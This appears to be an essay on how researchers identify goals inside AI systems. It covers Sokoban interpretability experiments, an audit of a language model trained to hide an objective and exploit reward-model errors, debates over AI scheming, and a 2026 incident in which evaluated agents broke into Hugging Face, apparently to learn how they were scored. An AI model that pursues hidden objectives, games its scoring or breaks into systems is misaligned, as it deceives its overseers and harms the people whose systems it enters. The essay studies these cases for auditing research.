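When the researchers removed stored information from the 59 channels they had identified with paths, the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Editing the path channels changed the network's next move as intended in 88.1% of cases. After the researchers increased the strength of the path-extending connections by a factor of 1.4, a network trained on 10 by 10 boards solved a 40 by 40 level. An explanation that lets people improve a system in a way they predicted deserves more trust than one that only fits past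 behaviour.

Taufeeque and colleagues say that this network settles whether mesa-optimisers that act in an environment exist. They regard the numbers in the path channels as something like a value, because targets raise them, obstacles lower them and the network selects the paths with higher numbers. This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 finding that the network doesn't search, although the earlier study didn't rule out a search that used a different measure of value. The newer study shows competing pieces of path and a mechanism for choosing between them, which is good evidence that the network does some search. It is less clear whether the network explicitly represents its objective. It has channels that mark the targets, and it uses those squares as destinations for boxes when it builds paths back from them. But the targets have this role because of the connections between channels,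 and there may be no separate state that represents the network's goal.

The network prefers short routes, although its path channels do not represent a route's length. Training encouraged this preference by deducting 0.1 points for every step. The network usually chooses a shorter route because the route's two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this knowledge to make it take the longer of two paths. An observer who scored its behaviour would probably say that it aimed at short solutions, and would usually predict its choices correctly, even though the path channels contain no such aim.

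The most direct test of a represented target would be to edit the channels that mark targets so that they marked an ordinary floor square. If the network then pushed a box to that square by whatever route was open, and made a new plan when someone blocked the way, the marking would do most of what a represented goal is supposed to do.

### Searching for an objective that someone has hidden

In most studies of large models, nobody knows the right answer in advance. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, dealt with this by training a language model to have a particular hidden objective. The model learned about errors in the systems that score AI answers during training, and learned to exploit some of them. It also began to exploit errors it had not been rewarded for exploiting, which suggests that it had learned something more general than the exploits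 it was trained on.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was, and three of them found it. The teams used the model's behaviour, its training data and an analysis of features in its activations. The result shows that an audit can uncover a hidden objective in at least one favourable case. It is weaker evidence about representation, because a team that infers an objective from training documents has identified what the model tends to pursue, perhaps correctly, without finding the internal state responsible. Objectives that arise by accident may also be harder to find, because they need not leave clear traces in the training data.

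### Objections to looking inside

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes can find goals, partly because different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, and even a single system may have several ways of pursuing it. A probe that recognises the search for cheese in one mouse might fail on another.

Researchers tested whether a network's goal can be read from its weights, the fixed numbers that training produces. They used up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two sorting tasks, and gave the weights to another classifier to identify each network's task. It did no better than chance. The researchers conclude that goals are not directly encoded.

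The experiment supports much less than that. The classifier's input was raw weights, whereas the studies of grids and Sokoban probed activations in a running system. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the kind of classifier they used might also explain the failure. And by Butlin's standard, a network that has learned only to sort data points has a function but no goal, so the experiment may not have included any goals to find.

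The point about different internal means is sound, but it only limits how far a finding generalises. Researchers can still study one network, change the state they have identified and see what happens. In the Sokoban case, Taufeeque and colleagues also found similar mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately, though all had the same design.

Another objection is that a goal can depend on facts outside the system. A mouse may be searching for cheese while aware only of searching for something yellow, and an astronaut on her way to the Evening Star is on her way to Venus whether she knows it or not. This is a reason to be careful about labels, because a probe may find a state that guides the mouse without showing whether "yellow thing" or "cheese" better describes what the state is about. The thermostat with the badly fitted knob had the same problem. Someone who can't name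 the content precisely can still discover that a certain state makes the mouse turn left.

Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research showing that, in mice, some brain cells tracked how far the animal had got through a task, apparently without representing the particular goal. If AI agents work this way, searching for a separate internal state for each goal could miss what guides them. It would still be worth asking how the animal recognizes that it has finished.

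### Attitudes as well as contents

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues for interpreting AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be, which are more specific than features or concepts. He thinks these attitudes are central to how we explain people and will probably be central for AI too. He challenges researchers to build "thought logging" systems, which would record all of an AI system's relevant attitudes over time.

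For the model on the grid, such a log would have separate entries for "believes that the goal is at row 3" and "wants to be at row 3". Existing probes identify at most what the two entries share, the reference to row 3. Chalmers examines probing and other current methods, including reading a model's written reasoning. He also draws on philosophical theories of what gives a mental state its content, because a log would have to record both which attitude a state is and what it is about. The proposal shows what a complete attribution of a goal would contain, but anyone who doubts that AI systems have beliefs and desires will want evidence of them before accepting the log's entries.

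Researchers can also find attitudes too easily. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) warns of this by comparing research on AI "scheming", or the secret pursuit of unwanted goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when some researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. Arghal and colleagues cite the comparison when they say that evidence of scheming is still limited, often anecdotal, and hard to interpret without clear hypotheses, controls or knowledge of mechanisms. The warning also applies to internal studies, because a probe result without a baseline can mislead people as easily as a vivid transcript.

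### What moved the agents in the Hugging Face incident?

In practice, attributions of goals still fall far short of this standard, as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour, their reasoning and how they worked together. It reported in August that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how their evaluation was scored, and less by stealing the answers.

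That is sensible evidence to use, and better than a record of the break-in alone, because written reasoning can show which purpose an agent mentioned before it acted. But the agent also produces this reasoning, which may leave out or misdescribe what led to the action, so METR's word "seemed" is appropriate.

Another behavioural test would be to tell similar agents, in a sealed copy of the evaluation, exactly how the scoring works. It would support METR's account if they then stopped trying to break in, and count against it if they carried on until they had the answers. Neither result would show where the goal was represented. If one agent passed the goal to others in a message, the message represented the goal outside any single network, and removing that message alone might have stopped the agents that had not yet read it.

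To show that an agent itself represented the goal, researchers would have to find a state that existed before the attempt and represented finding out about the scoring, not just the scoring system. They would then have to change that state without changing the agent's knowledge or abilities, and see whether the agent looked for something else.
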